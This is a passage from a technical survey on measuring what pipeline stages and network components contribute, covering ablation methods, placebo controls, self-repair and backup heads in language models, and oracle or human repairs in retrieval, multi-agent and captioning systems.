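Sometimes the choice of replacement makes little difference. In *CUE-R*, Jain and Vedam (2026) tested language models on HotpotQA, a benchmark of questions that need facts from several passages. On 200 questions, Qwen-3 8B answered 58.5% correctly with all the retrieved passages, 28.5% with one passage removed, and 27.0% with that passage replaced by a related one that didn't support the answer. For GPT-5.2, on 100 questions, the figures were 69%, 48% and 49%. Qwen-3 8B also scored 35.4% with each of three kinds of irrelevant passage: a random one, one similar to the question, and one similar to the removed passage.

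To check whether any edit would change accuracy, the researchers added a second copy of the chosen passage, and Qwen-3 8B's accuracy stayed at 58.5%. Removing a typical passage would probably cause a smaller drop than 30 points, because the researchers preferred to remove passages that the model reported using and that the benchmark lists as support for the answer.

The choice of replacement makes some difference in *Does More Retrieved Evidence Help Visual Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Diffusion Language Models?* (2026). The system in that study decides whether to use a retrieved page by comparing it with a stand-in. It accepted 49.0% of pages when the stand-in was a blank white page, 53.4% with an unrelated real page, and 55.6% with a shuffled version of the retrieved page. Final accuracy varied by only 1.5 points.

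If the replacement is plausible but wrong, the model may accept false information on a point it could have got right by itself. Suppose a model is asked for the capital of Australia and the retrieved passage names Canberra. Without the passage, the model will probably still answer "Canberra". If the passage is changed to name Sydney, the model may answer "Sydney". This shows that the passage can influence the answer, but not that the model needed the passage to answer correctly.

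The drop after misinformation has two parts:

original − wrong = (original − empty) + (empty − wrong).

If accuracy is 80% with the original passages, 70% with none and 30% with false ones, the original passages contribute 10 points. Replacing them with false ones lowers accuracy by 50 points, 40 of which come from the harm done by false information. An engineer deciding whether to keep the stage needs the 10-point figure, while one worried about the stage's errors needs the whole 50-point drop.

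*RAG-Stress* (2026) distinguishes adopting a false answer from losing the right one, as Gong and colleagues did when they compared misleading frames with missing ones. It takes questions that a model answers correctly without retrieval, edits one statement in the evidence to support a particular wrong answer, and counts how often the model gives that answer. In one example, the edited evidence supported *Uncharted* instead of the correct answer, *Tomb Raider*. The model kept the right answer under a "soft" prompt but switched under a "strict" one. Strict prompts led to more of these errors across systems and datasets, so the harm from a faulty stage also depends on the instructions given to the next stage.

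### Ablation inside a neural network

Researchers who study the inside of a neural network call a knockout an ablation. A component of a network always outputs numbers, and no number reliably means "nothing". Zero ablation sets the output to zero, and mean ablation sets it to its average over many inputs. Resample ablation, a form of activation patching, uses the component's output on another, randomly chosen input. Li and Janson's optimal ablation uses the constant a* that does the least damage:

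a* = the value of a that minimizes the average of L(model with the component fixed at a, original model),

where L measures how far the two models' predictions differ. All four methods delete everything the component conveyed about the current input. Li and Janson therefore attribute any damage beyond that of optimal ablation to spoofing. Zero and mean ablation each use one constant and resampling uses a random mixture of constants, so none of them can do less damage than the best constant.

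Li and Janson tested GPT-2 small, an early language model, on sentences where it must work out which of two people receives something. For the median component, optimal ablation caused 11.1% as much loss as zero ablation, 17.7% as much as resampling and 33.0% as much as mean ablation. So most of the importance that the older methods assigned to a typical component came from spoofing.

Later work shows that replacing an output with zero can mislead. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) places each replacement on a scale set by a component's values for two opposite inputs. Suppose a neuron outputs 6 for a true statement and 2 for a false one. The midpoint, 4, favors neither. Zero lies beyond the value for "false", so zero ablation pushes the model toward "false" instead of only removing the signal. Zero ablation can also make a result look better than it is. *Through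 the Looking Glass* (2026) kept a chosen set of components and replaced all the others. The model made its original prediction in 33% of cases with zeros and 3% with resampling, partly because zeros also removed components that worked against that prediction.

Optimal ablation has not settled which replacement is best. In *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026) kept 26 components of GPT-2 small and ablated the rest on the same kind of task. The 26 components recovered 96% of the model's performance with mean ablation, 91% with optimal ablation and 64% with resampling, but they reproduced 41% of the model's errors with resampling and only 10% with optimal ablation. The choice of replacement may matter less for large effects. In *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026), ablating five selected components of Llama-3.1-8B lowered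 its score on school math problems by about 41% with zeros and 36% with means. Ablating five random components as a control lowered it by about 6%.

### Removing the answer from rewritten text

Li, Hua and colleagues (2026), in *Answer Presence Drives RAG Rewriting Gains*, used knockouts and placebos to find out why rewriting retrieved text can help. In their pipelines, a large language model, the rewriter, condenses the retrieved passages into a summary, and another model, the reader, answers from that summary. This can raise small readers' scores by tens of points. The usual explanation is that the summary organizes the evidence better, but the reader might just be copying the answer from it. The rewriter also sees the question, and about 80% of its summaries contained the correct answer word for word.

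Li and colleagues edited the summaries in four ways and reran the reader:

- **Removal:** they replaced every occurrence of the correct answer with a mask token, the word MASK in square brackets.
- **Placebo:** they replaced a random stretch of other words, equal in length to the answer, with the same token.
- **Insertion at the start:** they put "Note:" and the correct answer before the summary.
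- **Insertion in the middle:** they put the correct answer at a sentence break near the midpoint.

They used removal and the placebo on summaries that contained the answer, and the two insertions on summaries that lacked it.

The experiment had twelve runs, combining four pairs of reader and dataset with three ways of rewriting. The first used one rewriter, the second a rewriter from a different model family, and the third added a checker that could revise unsupported sentences. Answers were scored by F1, which measures their word overlap with the correct answer, here on a scale from 0 to 100. The main comparison covers questions whose answer appeared in both the original passages and the summary. Each row of the table gives the range over three runs.

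| Reader and dataset | Change after removal | Change after placebo | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, HotpotQA | −37 to −44 | −9 to −13 | −28 to −33 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, 2WikiMultihopQA | −39 to −45 | −6 to −13 | −31 to −33 |
| GLM-4.7, HotpotQA | −49 to −65 | −1 to +1 | −49 to −64 |
| Qwen3.5-35B, HotpotQA | −37 to −47 | +2 to +4 | −41 to −49 |

Removing the answer lowered F1 by 28 to 64 points more than the placebo did. The comparison with the placebo mattered most for Qwen2.5-7B. In one of its runs, removal lowered F1 by 40.7 points and the placebo lowered it by 12.5, so the effect of removal would have looked much larger without the comparison.

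These results are strong evidence that the readers relied on the answer's presence in the summary. They are weaker evidence for the claim in the paper's title that the answer's presence explains the gains from rewriting, because a large knockout effect can occur even when rewriting brings no gain. With GLM-4.7, a single rewriter lowered F1 slightly, from 73.7 to 72.1, yet removing the answer from its summaries lowered F1 by 64 points more than the placebo did.

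The gain from rewriting is the difference in F1 between the summary and the original passages, but all four edits changed only the summary. If the researchers had also removed the answer from the original passages, F1 would probably have fallen there too. In the main comparison, both texts contained the answer, so its presence alone cannot explain why the summary worked better. The answer may have been easier to find in a short summary, which would be a benefit of condensing the evidence as well as of stating the answer.

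Another result does suggest that the rewriter often picks out the answer, which is the reader's job. When Li and colleagues hid the question from one rewriter, the share of its HotpotQA summaries containing the answer fell from 79% to 50%, and the summaries became nearly four times as long.

The insertions had much smaller effects than removal. Putting the answer at the start raised F1 in 10 of the 12 runs, by 0.7 to 9.7 points. Putting it in the middle lowered F1 in 9 of the 12, with changes ranging from −13.3 to +5.5 points. A name inserted in the middle of a summary may be confusing because nothing connects it to the question.

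The insertion tests also covered a different kind of question from the removal tests. On HotpotQA with Qwen2.5-7B, 252 of the 363 questions whose summaries lacked the answer were yes/no questions. Evidence rarely contains the word "yes" even when it answers the question, and adding "Note: yes" is not much like restoring a missing fact. The small gains from insertion are therefore consistent with the large losses from removal but only weakly confirm them.

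### Five replacement tokens

In an older test for copied answers, which has no placebo, a researcher masks the answer in the summary and compares the reader's score on that with its score on the original passages. If the reader still scores higher with the masked summary, the researcher credits the remaining gain to better-organized evidence.

Li and colleagues repeated this test with five replacements for the answer, using Qwen2.5-7B on 477 HotpotQA questions and 829 from 2WikiMultihopQA. The table gives F1 relative to the original passages.

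| Replacement for the answer | HotpotQA | 2WikiMultihopQA |
|---|---|---|
| MASK in square brackets | −3.98 | +4.12 |
| REMOVED in square brackets | −8.85 | −4.31 |
| "the answer was removed" | −6.67 | −6.36 |
| "thing" | −9.07 | −7.81 |
| Three hash signs | −6.59 | −3.33 |

On 2WikiMultihopQA, replacing the removed words with the usual mask token left a gain of 4.12 points, which a researcher could have attributed to better organization. Each of the four alternative replacements produced a loss instead. All five replaced the same words in the same summaries, so the spread of almost 12 points must come mainly from how the replacement affected the reader model.

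Li and colleagues conclude that the positive result is largely an artifact of the mask token. But the alternative replacements may also affect the result. "The answer was removed" could discourage the reader from answering, and "thing" could pass for an answer. The experiment shows that the sign of the remaining gain is unreliable, but it doesn't identify a neutral token that would give the true value.

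Removal causes a large drop with any of these replacements. The unedited 2WikiMultihopQA summaries scored 62.2, and the score fell by 40.5 points with the mask token and by 52.4 with "thing".

### What the placebo cancels

Removal and the placebo both insert a mask token, delete words and rerun the reader. Subtracting one change from the other cancels the effects of these steps if they are the same wherever the token appears, but they may not be. A mask token after "the film's director was" falls exactly where the relevant information would be, and it could do more harm there than in an irrelevant sentence. Li and colleagues acknowledge that this interaction between the token and its position could affect their estimate. All twelve runs used the same token, so they can't show how large the interaction is.

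Removal may also change more words than the placebo when the answer appears repeatedly, because it replaces every occurrence, while the placebo replaces one random stretch of text. The answer is often a name, whereas a random stretch may be an unimportant phrase, so masking a different name from the same summary would be a stricter placebo.

Even the size of the placebo effect is uncertain. In the five-token experiment, a similar placebo lowered the 2WikiMultihopQA score by 1.9 points, compared with 12.6 points in the corresponding run of the main experiment. Using the smaller figure would make the estimated effect of removal about 10 points larger.

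A placebo also can't correct for information that the removal leaves behind. The edit deletes only the exact answer, so a summary that also states the answer in other words still reveals it. Li and colleagues searched the masked 2WikiMultihopQA summaries for shortened names, acronyms and years, and flagged 96 of 829, or 11.6%. Some of these were false alarms, such as "heart" where the answer was "heart attack", but the search couldn't detect full paraphrases, so the true share could be higher or lower. Excluding the flagged summaries raised the gain under the mask token from 4.12 points to 5.20, so the flagged leftovers don't explain the gain. Any remaining paraphrases would have helped the reader after removal, so the measured drop probably understates how much the reader relied on being given the answer.

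## Why a knockout can show no effect when the stage matters

When a knockout leaves performance unchanged, the pipeline may not use the stage, but there are three other possible explanations. Suppose a researcher replaces the extracted facts in the arithmetic pipeline with an empty message, and the final answers are as accurate as before.

| Explanation | What happened | Change that would reveal it |
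|---|---|---|
| The stage is unused | Later stages ignored the facts all along | None of the changes below produces a drop |
| A later stage rebuilds the output | The set-up stage took the facts from the original problem | Hide the original problem from later stages |
| A backup takes over | Another part, idle in normal runs, supplied the facts once they were missing | Hold the other parts at their original outputs |
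| The test is too weak | Accuracy fell by less than the experiment could detect | Run more items, or items that are harder to guess |

An engineer can safely delete an unused stage. If a later stage rebuilds the facts, deleting the extraction stage works only while that later stage has access to the original problem. If a backup takes over, deleting the stage leaves nothing to take over should the backup fail.

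### Causes that make no difference

In 1973, the philosopher David Lewis defined one event as causally dependent on another if the first would not have happened without the second. A knockout tests for this kind of dependence, and *The Quest for the Right Mediator* (Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2026) uses the same definition as the basis for interventions on neural networks. But as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation* (2001) explains, an event can have a cause it does not depend on.

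In a standard example, two assassins take aim at a dictator. The first fires and kills him. The second sees her fire and holds back, but he would have killed the dictator if she hadn't fired. The death does not depend on the first assassin, although her bullet caused it. Philosophers call this preemption, because her shot kept the second assassin from firing.

Another example is easier to turn into an experiment. Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's rock gets there first. As a short program, the situation looks like this:

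```
suzy_hits  = suzy_throws
billy_hits = billy_throws and not suzy_hits
shatters   = suzy_hits or billy_hits
```

If Suzy doesn't throw, `billy_hits` becomes true and the bottle shatters anyway, so a knockout of her throw shows no effect. But if `billy_hits` is held at its actual value, false, removing her throw saves the bottle. If `suzy_hits` is held at true and Billy's throw is removed, the bottle still shatters, so the test identifies Suzy's throw as the cause. In an AI system, researchers can similarly remove one part and freeze its possible backups, forcing them to repeat their original outputs.

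Freezing doesn't help if both rocks hit the bottle at the same moment. Billy's hit alone would shatter it, so holding that hit fixed hides the effect of Suzy's throw. Her throw makes a difference only if Billy's is removed. This case is called symmetric overdetermination.

Hall argues in *Two Concepts of Causation* that the word "cause" covers two different relations: dependence, where the effect would not have occurred without the cause, and production, where the cause helped bring the effect about. A knockout tests dependence, because it shows whether the output would change without the stage. It does not show which part produced the output in the original run. An engineer deciding whether to delete a stage mostly needs to know about dependence, while someone tracing a particular answer to its source needs to know about production.

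Testing each link of a pipeline separately doesn't show whether the final answer depends on the first stage. *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (Mueller, 2024) illustrates this with a hiker who sees a boulder rolling toward him, ducks and survives. He ducked because of the boulder and survived because he ducked, but he would also have survived without the boulder. Similarly, removing the extracted facts might make the set-up stage write "8 × 12" instead of "12 × 8". The calculation depends on the facts and the answer depends on the calculation, but the answer is 96 either way.

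### Rebuilding from the original problem

Bu and colleagues tested how well later stages can recover when they see the original problem. Their term for the underlying property is re-derivability, the degree to which a stage can reconstruct missing information by going back to the original input. They ran their four-stage pipeline on 120 arithmetic word problems with four open-weight models. In the faulty runs, they put a bogus step and a wrong answer into the first stage's message. They then showed the original problem to zero, one, two or three of the later stages, starting with the one that received the faulty message. They also ran each version without the fault. Their main measure is

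matched retention = accuracy with the fault / accuracy without the fault,

where the same number of stages see the problem in both runs.

| Model | Later stages shown the problem | Accuracy without fault | Accuracy with fault | Matched retention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 0 | 56.7% | 20.8% | 0.368 |
| Qwen3-14B | 3 | 86.7% | 60.0% | 0.692 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0 | 69.2% | 20.0% | 0.289 |
| Qwen3-8B | 3 | 80.8% | 57.5% | 0.711 |
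| Phi-4 | 0 | 83.3% | 19.2% | 0.230 |
| Phi-4 | 3 | 82.5% | 58.3% | 0.707 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0 | 20.0% | 13.3% | 0.667 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 3 | 38.3% | 36.7% | 0.957 |

The result is clearest for Phi-4. The fault lowered its accuracy by 64 points when no later stage received the problem and by 24 points when all three did. Its accuracy without the fault hardly changed between the two conditions, so access to the problem must have helped it recover from the fault.

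For Qwen3-14B, seeing the problem raised accuracy by 39 points with the fault and by 30 points without it. Much of the gain therefore came from fixing a weakness the pipeline had even without the fault. The 9-point difference between the gains has a 95% interval from −2.5 to +20.8, and the experiment could reliably detect only differences of about 18 points or more. In a three-stage version of the pipeline, the corresponding difference was 43 points, and it was detectable on all four models.

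Most of the recovery came from showing the problem to one later stage. With the fault, Qwen3-14B scored 20.8% when no later stage saw the problem, 53.3% when one did, and 60.0% when two or three did. Matched retention rose from 0.368 with no later stage to 0.762 with one, then fell to 0.692 with two and stayed there with three. It fell because, between one and two stages, accuracy rose more without the fault (from 70.0% to 86.7%) than with it.

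Llama's high retention does not show that it is robust. Without the fault or the original problem, its pipeline solved only 24 of the 120 problems, so the fault had few right answers to turn wrong. The fault reduced the number solved by a net 8, and the 95% interval for retention runs from 0.41 to 1.00. Llama solved 51.7% of the problems when it answered each in a single call, so splitting the task into stages had already removed most of its accuracy. Knocking out a stage in such a weak pipeline could easily look harmless.

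The type of task can also hide a knockout's effect. Bu and colleagues tested the fault on six other types of reasoning task. Accuracy collapsed on tasks that required keeping track of a changing state, but stayed almost the same on tasks with only two possible answers, where a model can lose the relevant information and still guess correctly half the time.

#### Content or length

Showing a stage the original problem also makes its prompt longer. To separate the effect of the problem's content from the effect of a longer prompt, Bu and colleagues gave all three later stages a copy of the problem with some or all of its words replaced by blanks. The table gives each model's accuracy with the fault as a fraction of its accuracy without the fault when all three stages saw the full problem.

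| Model | All words blanked | No words blanked |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 0.221 | 0.692 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.247 | 0.711 |
| Phi-4 | 0.222 | 0.707 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.370 | 0.957 |

The ratio rose as more words became visible, apart from a tie between Llama's first two levels. With every word blanked, each model's accuracy was within two points of its score when no later stage received the problem. Prompt length can't explain this, because Phi-4 did much worse with the blanked version even though it was 3% longer than the full one.

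Adding another stage doesn't help by itself either. Bu and colleagues added an inspector, an agent that checks the others' work. Accuracy was 36 to 61 points higher when the inspector could see the original problem than when it couldn't. On the two Qwen models, the inspector without the problem corrected no wrong answers. Passing along all the earlier messages instead of just the latest also brought no detectable gain over the ordinary pipeline, because the faulty message was among them.

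#### When the message says nothing

These results show that later stages can use the original problem, but not whether they still use the first stage's message when they have both. Bu and colleagues tested this by showing the problem to all three later stages and replacing the faulty message with a fixed, uninformative line. The fixed line did better than the faulty message by 20.8 points on Phi-4 and 12.5 on Llama. They detected no difference on the Qwen models, where the estimates were −2.5 points for Qwen3-14B (95% interval −14.2 to +9.2) and +5.8 for Qwen3-8B (−5.0 to +16.7).

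One line is also much shorter than the message it replaced, so Bu and colleagues added a version with meaningless filler of the same length as the faulty message. The next table shows the accuracy for both versions, the faulty message and the stage's own message.

| First stage's message | Qwen3-14B | Qwen3-8B | Phi-4 | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Its own, without the fault | 86.7% | 80.8% | 82.5% | 38.3% |
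| Faulty | 60.0% | 57.5% | 58.3% | 36.7% |
| Uninformative line | 57.5% | 63.3% | 79.2% | 49.2% |
| Filler of equal length | 40.8% | 60.0% | 82.5% | 42.5% |

On Phi-4, replacing the first stage's message with filler did not change accuracy, because the later stages could work from the original problem. When they could not see the problem, corrupting that message lowered accuracy from 83.3% to 19.2%. A researcher who ran only the knockout might therefore wrongly conclude that the first stage is useless. A null result also doesn't mean that mistakes at the stage are harmless, since the faulty message still lowered Phi-4's accuracy by 24 points.

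Qwen3-14B evidently relied on the stage's message. Replacing that message with the uninformative line lowered accuracy by 29 points, and replacing it with the filler lowered accuracy by 46. The uninformative line and the faulty message gave similar accuracy because an empty message and a false one happened to do about the same damage. Comparing only those two might suggest that the model ignored the message, and only a comparison with the original run shows that it didn't.

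On Llama, the pipeline with the uninformative line scored 11 points higher than with the first stage's own message, and nearly as high as a single call. The first stage seems to have made this pipeline worse.

The prompts may have limited how much the later stages rebuilt. They still told each stage that it did not have the original problem, even though another line gave it the problem for reference. Some models may have handled that contradiction better than others.

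### Self-repair inside a neural network

A similar recovery can happen inside a single neural network, when later parts make up for the loss of an earlier part during the same run. Researchers call this self-repair. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) studied it in a language model with 7 billion parameters in *The Hydra Effect*.

Such a model consists of layers that each add their output to a running total. The model turns the final total into a score, or logit, for every possible next word. A layer's direct effect on a word's score is what its own output adds to that score. Its total effect also includes what later layers do with that output, and researchers measure it by ablating the layer and running the later layers on the changed running total. McGrath and colleagues found that the total effect was smaller than the direct effect for most layers and prompts. One would expect it to be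 at least as large, because ablating a layer also removes information that later layers use.

"The Hydra Effect" used 1,209 prompts that ask for a fact, such as which sport Honus Wagner played. It replaced a layer's output with that layer's output on other prompts and measured how the direct effects of later layers changed. In one example, replacing the output of attention layer 18, which brings in information from earlier words, made attention layer 20 contribute much more. This is called the Hydra effect, after the monster that grows new heads when one is cut off. In the middle of the network, the later changes made up for about 70% of the lost score.

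Some of this compensation came from a different mechanism, which McGrath and colleagues call erasure. Certain later layers normally lower the score of the most likely word, and they lower it less when an earlier layer stops raising it. The difference can be seen in a simplified version of their toy model, where x is the contribution of the ablated layer, f is the response of later layers, and y = x + f is the result.

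| Mechanism | Normal run | After ablation |
|---|---|---|
| Self-repair by a backup | x = 5, f = 0, y = 5 | x = 0, f = 5, y = 5 |
| Erasure | x = 5, f = −5, y = 0 | x = 0, f = 0, y = 0 |

Backup and erasure both leave the final output unchanged after an ablation. With a backup, the layer normally produced the result, and another part took over once it was ablated. With erasure, a later layer was already cancelling the ablated layer's contribution. The two cases can't be told apart from the final output alone, so McGrath and colleagues also measured what each later layer contributed.

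Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, tested smaller parts and more varied text. They ablated single attention heads, which are the units that make up an attention layer, in several families of models. They defined

self-repair = change in the correct word's score − change in the head's direct effect.

If a head normally adds 0.5 to the score and removing it lowers the score by only 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. Rushing and Nanda found self-repair in many heads in the later layers, but it was usually incomplete and varied greatly from word to word. Sometimes removing a head raised the score.

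Part of this effect came from a normalization step, which divides the running total by a measure of its size before the model calculates its scores. Removing a head tends to shrink the total, so the division makes the remaining contributions larger. Rushing and Nanda estimate very roughly that this explains up to 30% of self-repair. This rescaling happens even when no backup takes over the head's job, so a replacement can hide an effect as well as exaggerate one.

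If a network fully repairs the loss of a head with a large direct effect, the head could be described as irrelevant, or as important but compensated for. Hall's distinction suggests that both descriptions are partly right. The output doesn't depend on the head, but the head may still have helped produce it.

### Removing a part together with its backups

Once a knockout has triggered self-repair, a second knockout can help find the backup. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tested a method for this on GPT-2 small. Given "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Mary". Earlier research had identified three "name-mover" heads that help it pick the right name, and eight backup heads.

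Removing the three main heads reduced the right name's score advantage over the wrong name from 2.57 to 2.29. This small drop understates how much the heads matter, since the backups' combined contribution rose from 0.57 to 1.68 at the same time. Removing all eleven heads did much more damage than expected from their separate effects.

A test of the intact model can easily miss such backups. A completely idle backup and an irrelevant head look the same there, because removing either one changes nothing. Conditional co-ablation therefore tests each candidate twice:

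1. Remove the candidate from the intact model and measure how much the output changes.
2. Remove the main heads, then remove the candidate as well, and measure the additional change.
3. Subtract the first change from the second.

A large positive difference means the candidate became more important once the main heads were gone. Gong, Lu and colleagues measured changes in the model's predictions for all possible next words, so the method can be used without knowing the right answer.

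#### Why the most damaging set may be the wrong one

A simpler approach would be to remove the main part along with various others and choose the combination that does the most damage. Suppose removing part A lowers a system's accuracy from 80% to 78%, and a researcher wants to know whether part B or part C is A's backup.

| Candidate | Accuracy lost with A present | Accuracy lost with A already gone | Difference |
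|---|---|---|---|
| B | 1 point | 48 points | 47 points |
| C | 70 points | 70 points | 0 points |

Removing A and C does the most damage, leaving 8% accuracy, while removing A and B leaves 30%. B is still the likely backup for A, because it becomes important only when A is gone. The system needs C whether or not A is working, so C is not a backup for A.

The GPT-2 results show the same problem. Gong, Lu and colleagues ranked all the other heads and checked how often a known backup head ranked above a head that wasn't a backup. With conditional co-ablation, it did 94% of the time. The figure was 76% for a ranking based only on the damage done after removing the main heads, and 67% for the best ranking based on the intact model.

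They also tested whether the eight top-ranked heads carried out the repair. They removed the main heads and froze those eight at their original outputs so that they could not compensate. This is like holding Billy's miss fixed while removing Suzy's throw.

| Heads frozen | Further loss in preference for the right name |
|---|---|
| The eight known backups | 0.57 |
| Top eight from conditional co-ablation | 0.90 |
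| Top eight by damage after the first removal | 0.03 |
| Eight random heads | 0.27 |

The heads that ranked highest by damage did almost none of the repair. They seem to matter for other reasons, since removing them along with the main heads changed the model's predictions on unrelated text about five times as much as removing the known backups did.

However, the damage-based set looked best on another test. Researchers often try to explain a behavior with a small group of heads, called a circuit, and check whether the circuit responds to a knockout as the full model does. A smaller gap between the two responses means a more complete circuit. The gap was 0.47 with the original circuit, 0.24 after adding the heads from conditional co-ablation, and 0.18 after adding the damage-based set. The known circuit, including its documented backups, had a gap of 0.30. A set of heads can evidently reproduce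 the size of the full model's response without containing the right backups.

Conditional co-ablation didn't identify the backups perfectly either. Removing its top eight heads along with the main ones gave a preference for the right name that differed by 0.99 from the result of removing the known backups. For random heads the difference was 1.24, which is not much worse. However, the selected heads matched the known backups more closely than the random heads did in their effect on the model's predictions as a whole.

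Two controls make it less likely that the method merely picks heads that respond to any disruption. When Gong, Lu and colleagues started by removing other groups of three heads whose removal did similar damage, the method no longer found the known backups. When they stopped the normalization step from rescaling the remaining contributions, the method's ranking of the backups improved. Evidence from other tasks is weaker. Across twelve further tests, the method's scores agreed with the freezing results in eleven, but the average rank correlation was only 0.12.

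The method also requires researchers to know which part to remove first. Mueller points out that this is harder if two parts do the same job at the same time, because removing either one alone may have no visible effect. Researchers would then have to search through combinations of parts. As of 2024, Mueller knew of no confirmed case in a large language model. Mueller also noted that when parts have similar effects, those effects usually add up, so removing one part has at least some effect. A large network has too many combinations to test, but a pipeline with four stages has only fifteen.

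## Repair: what the supplied ground truth must and must not contain

When a repair improves the final answers, the obvious conclusion is that the stage's errors were costing the system that much accuracy. The argument has three premises:

1. The supplied output is correct.
2. It contains only what a perfect version of the stage would have passed on.
3. It arrives in a form that the next stage can use.

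If all three premises hold, the gain equals the performance lost to the stage's errors. Suppose the extraction stage of the arithmetic pipeline should report that there are 12 boxes of 8 pens. Each of these messages breaks one premise.

| Supplied message | Problem | Likely effect on the measured gain |
|---|---|---|
| "12 boxes, 6 pens in each" | The facts are wrong | Too small |
| "12 boxes, 8 pens in each, 96 pens in all" | It does the later stages' work | Too large |
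| A photograph of a correct handwritten note | The next stage reads only text | Too small |

The format of the supplied answer can also exaggerate the gain, because an oracle's neat sentence may be easier to use than the stage's rambling output even when both state the same facts. To check this, a researcher can rewrite the stage's own output in the oracle's format, keeping its errors, and rerun the pipeline; any improvement then comes from the format.

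### Correct input for every stage

A researcher can also give every stage correct input, instead of repairing just one stage, and score each stage's own output. This shows how well each stage works when the stages before it have made no errors.

*PCFBench* (Chen, Shu and Ren, 2026) used this design on a pipeline that proposes improvements to photonic crystal fibers, which guide light with a fine internal structure such as a pattern of tiny holes. One agent identifies a fiber's type and geometry from images, a second estimates how much light it loses, a third explains the loss, and a fourth proposes a change. Each later agent received the earlier agents' own answers in one mode and the correct answers in the other.

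| Score | GPT-4o-mini, predicted input | GPT-4o-mini, correct input | Qwen-VL-Max, predicted input | Qwen-VL-Max, correct input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifying the loss | 48.0% | 62.0% | 44.5% | 55.5% |
| Identifying its cause | 39.5% | 54.5% | 38.0% | 51.0% |
| Choosing what to change | 32.5% | 48.5% | 47.5% | 58.0% |
| Proposing a sound change | 65.5% | 78.5% | 62.0% | 75.5% |

With GPT-4o-mini, mistakes by the first two agents lowered the third agent's score by 15 points. Even with correct input, the third agent scored 45.5 points below perfect, so most of its errors were its own. Repairing the third agent's output would instead test whether overwriting its explanation improved the fourth agent's proposal.

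The last row is closer to a repair because it scores the end of the pipeline. A proposal succeeds if it changes the fiber in the direction that expert rules recommend and by a reasonable amount. Supplying correct answers for all three earlier agents raised the success rate by 13 points with GPT-4o-mini and 13.5 with Qwen-VL-Max. This gain reflects the combined effect of the three agents' errors, so it doesn't show which agent to improve.

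Chen and colleagues also report a success rate that requires both the right fiber type and the right direction of change. It rose by 16.5 points with GPT-4o-mini, but part of that rise is automatic because the researchers supplied the fiber type. A final score should not count the output that a repair replaces.

### Human corrections

Sometimes people can write a stage's correct output. Nushi, Kamar and colleagues (2017), in *On Human Intellect and Machine Failures*, did this for a system that captions images in three steps. A visual detector lists objects and activities in the image, choosing from 1,000 common words. A language model, which doesn't see the image, turns the words into 500 candidate captions. A reranker then compares the captions with the image and picks one.

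For 1,000 images, the researchers paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to correct each component's output:

- **Detector:** workers saw the image and the list of words, and added or removed words.
- **Language model:** workers marked captions that read badly or described something implausible, and the researchers deleted them.
- **Reranker:** workers saw the image and the ten top captions in random order, and chose up to three that fit best. The most popular choice became the final caption.

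After each correction, the researchers ran the remaining components and had workers rate the final captions.

| Component corrected | Satisfactory captions | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.8% | |
| Visual detector | 68.0% | +10.2 |
| Language model | 59.3% | +1.5 |
| Reranker | 73.6% | +15.8 |
| All three | 86.9% | +29.1 |

The system's designers had expected improving the detector to help more than improving the reranker, but in the repairs the reranker helped more. The corrections and ratings cost $1,850 in total, and nearly half of that was spent on the language model, where corrections helped least.

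The workers who corrected the language model's output did not see the images. If they had, they could have deleted fluent captions that described the image wrongly. Filtering out those captions is the reranker's job, so some of the gain from repairing the reranker would have been attributed to the language model.

A perfect stage does only as well as its input allows, so its output may still lead to a wrong answer. Nushi and colleagues give "A cat playing a video game" as an example of an implausible caption. A worker who can't see the image should reject it, even though it could be correct for an unusual photograph.

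The 1.5-point gain probably understates what a perfect language model would add. Workers could delete bad captions but not write better ones, and they examined only captions that had reached the reranker's top ten. The reranker's repair was also limited, because for 19.2% of the images most workers found no suitable caption among the ten. The 15.8-point gain from that repair is therefore the value of choosing perfectly from the captions the other components supplied.

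The detector's required output format also limited its repair. One image needed the word "guitar", which was not in the system's vocabulary, so no correction to the word list could put it in the caption. The corrected lists also replaced the detector's recognition scores with scores based on agreement between workers, and the two kinds of score may not be equivalent for the components that use them.

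Few engineers can build a perfect component, so these gains are more useful for finding where improvement might help than for predicting what it will achieve. Nushi and colleagues suggest also testing imperfect fixes by applying only some of the workers' corrections.

### Simulator records

A simulator can supply correct outputs without human annotation because it holds a record of the scene it generated. *OmniSmartHome* (Jung, Yoo and colleagues, 2026) tested home assistants on spoken requests such as "Turn that off", where the speaker might be pointing at a device. The assistant could call tools that analyze the image and sound to find, for example, where a noise came from or which way someone was facing. In the repair, the tools returned the simulator's record instead of their own estimates. The table shows the results for one model, Qwen3-Omni-Think, on simulated scenes.

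| Tools available | Right device identified | Request handled correctly |
|---|---|---|
| None | 66.4% | 47.9% |
| Ordinary tools | 65.8% | 47.1% |
| Tools with correct outputs | 69.5% | 51.1% |
| Ordinary tools with guidance on their use | 70.9% | 54.1% |

Correcting the tools' outputs raised the share of requests the assistant handled correctly by 4.0 points, from 47.1% to 51.1%. But the assistant did slightly better with no tools than with the ordinary ones, so its score with perfect tools was only 3.2 points higher than with no tools.

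The 4-point gain may also understate the value of correct perception, because the assistant decides when to call a tool and receives a correct output only if it calls one. The last row supports this explanation. When Jung and colleagues added guidance on what evidence to gather next, the assistant did better with ordinary tools than it had with perfect ones. Improving how this assistant uses its tools might therefore help more than making the tools more accurate.

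Simulators make it easy to supply too much information. The ordinary sound tool reports only whether a noise comes from the left, middle or right. Even a perfect version would give only one of those three answers, so a repair that supplied exact coordinates would overstate the gain from a more accurate tool. Simulator records also exist only for simulated scenes, so Jung and colleagues could not run this repair on the 272 further episodes they recorded in real rooms.

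### Stronger models

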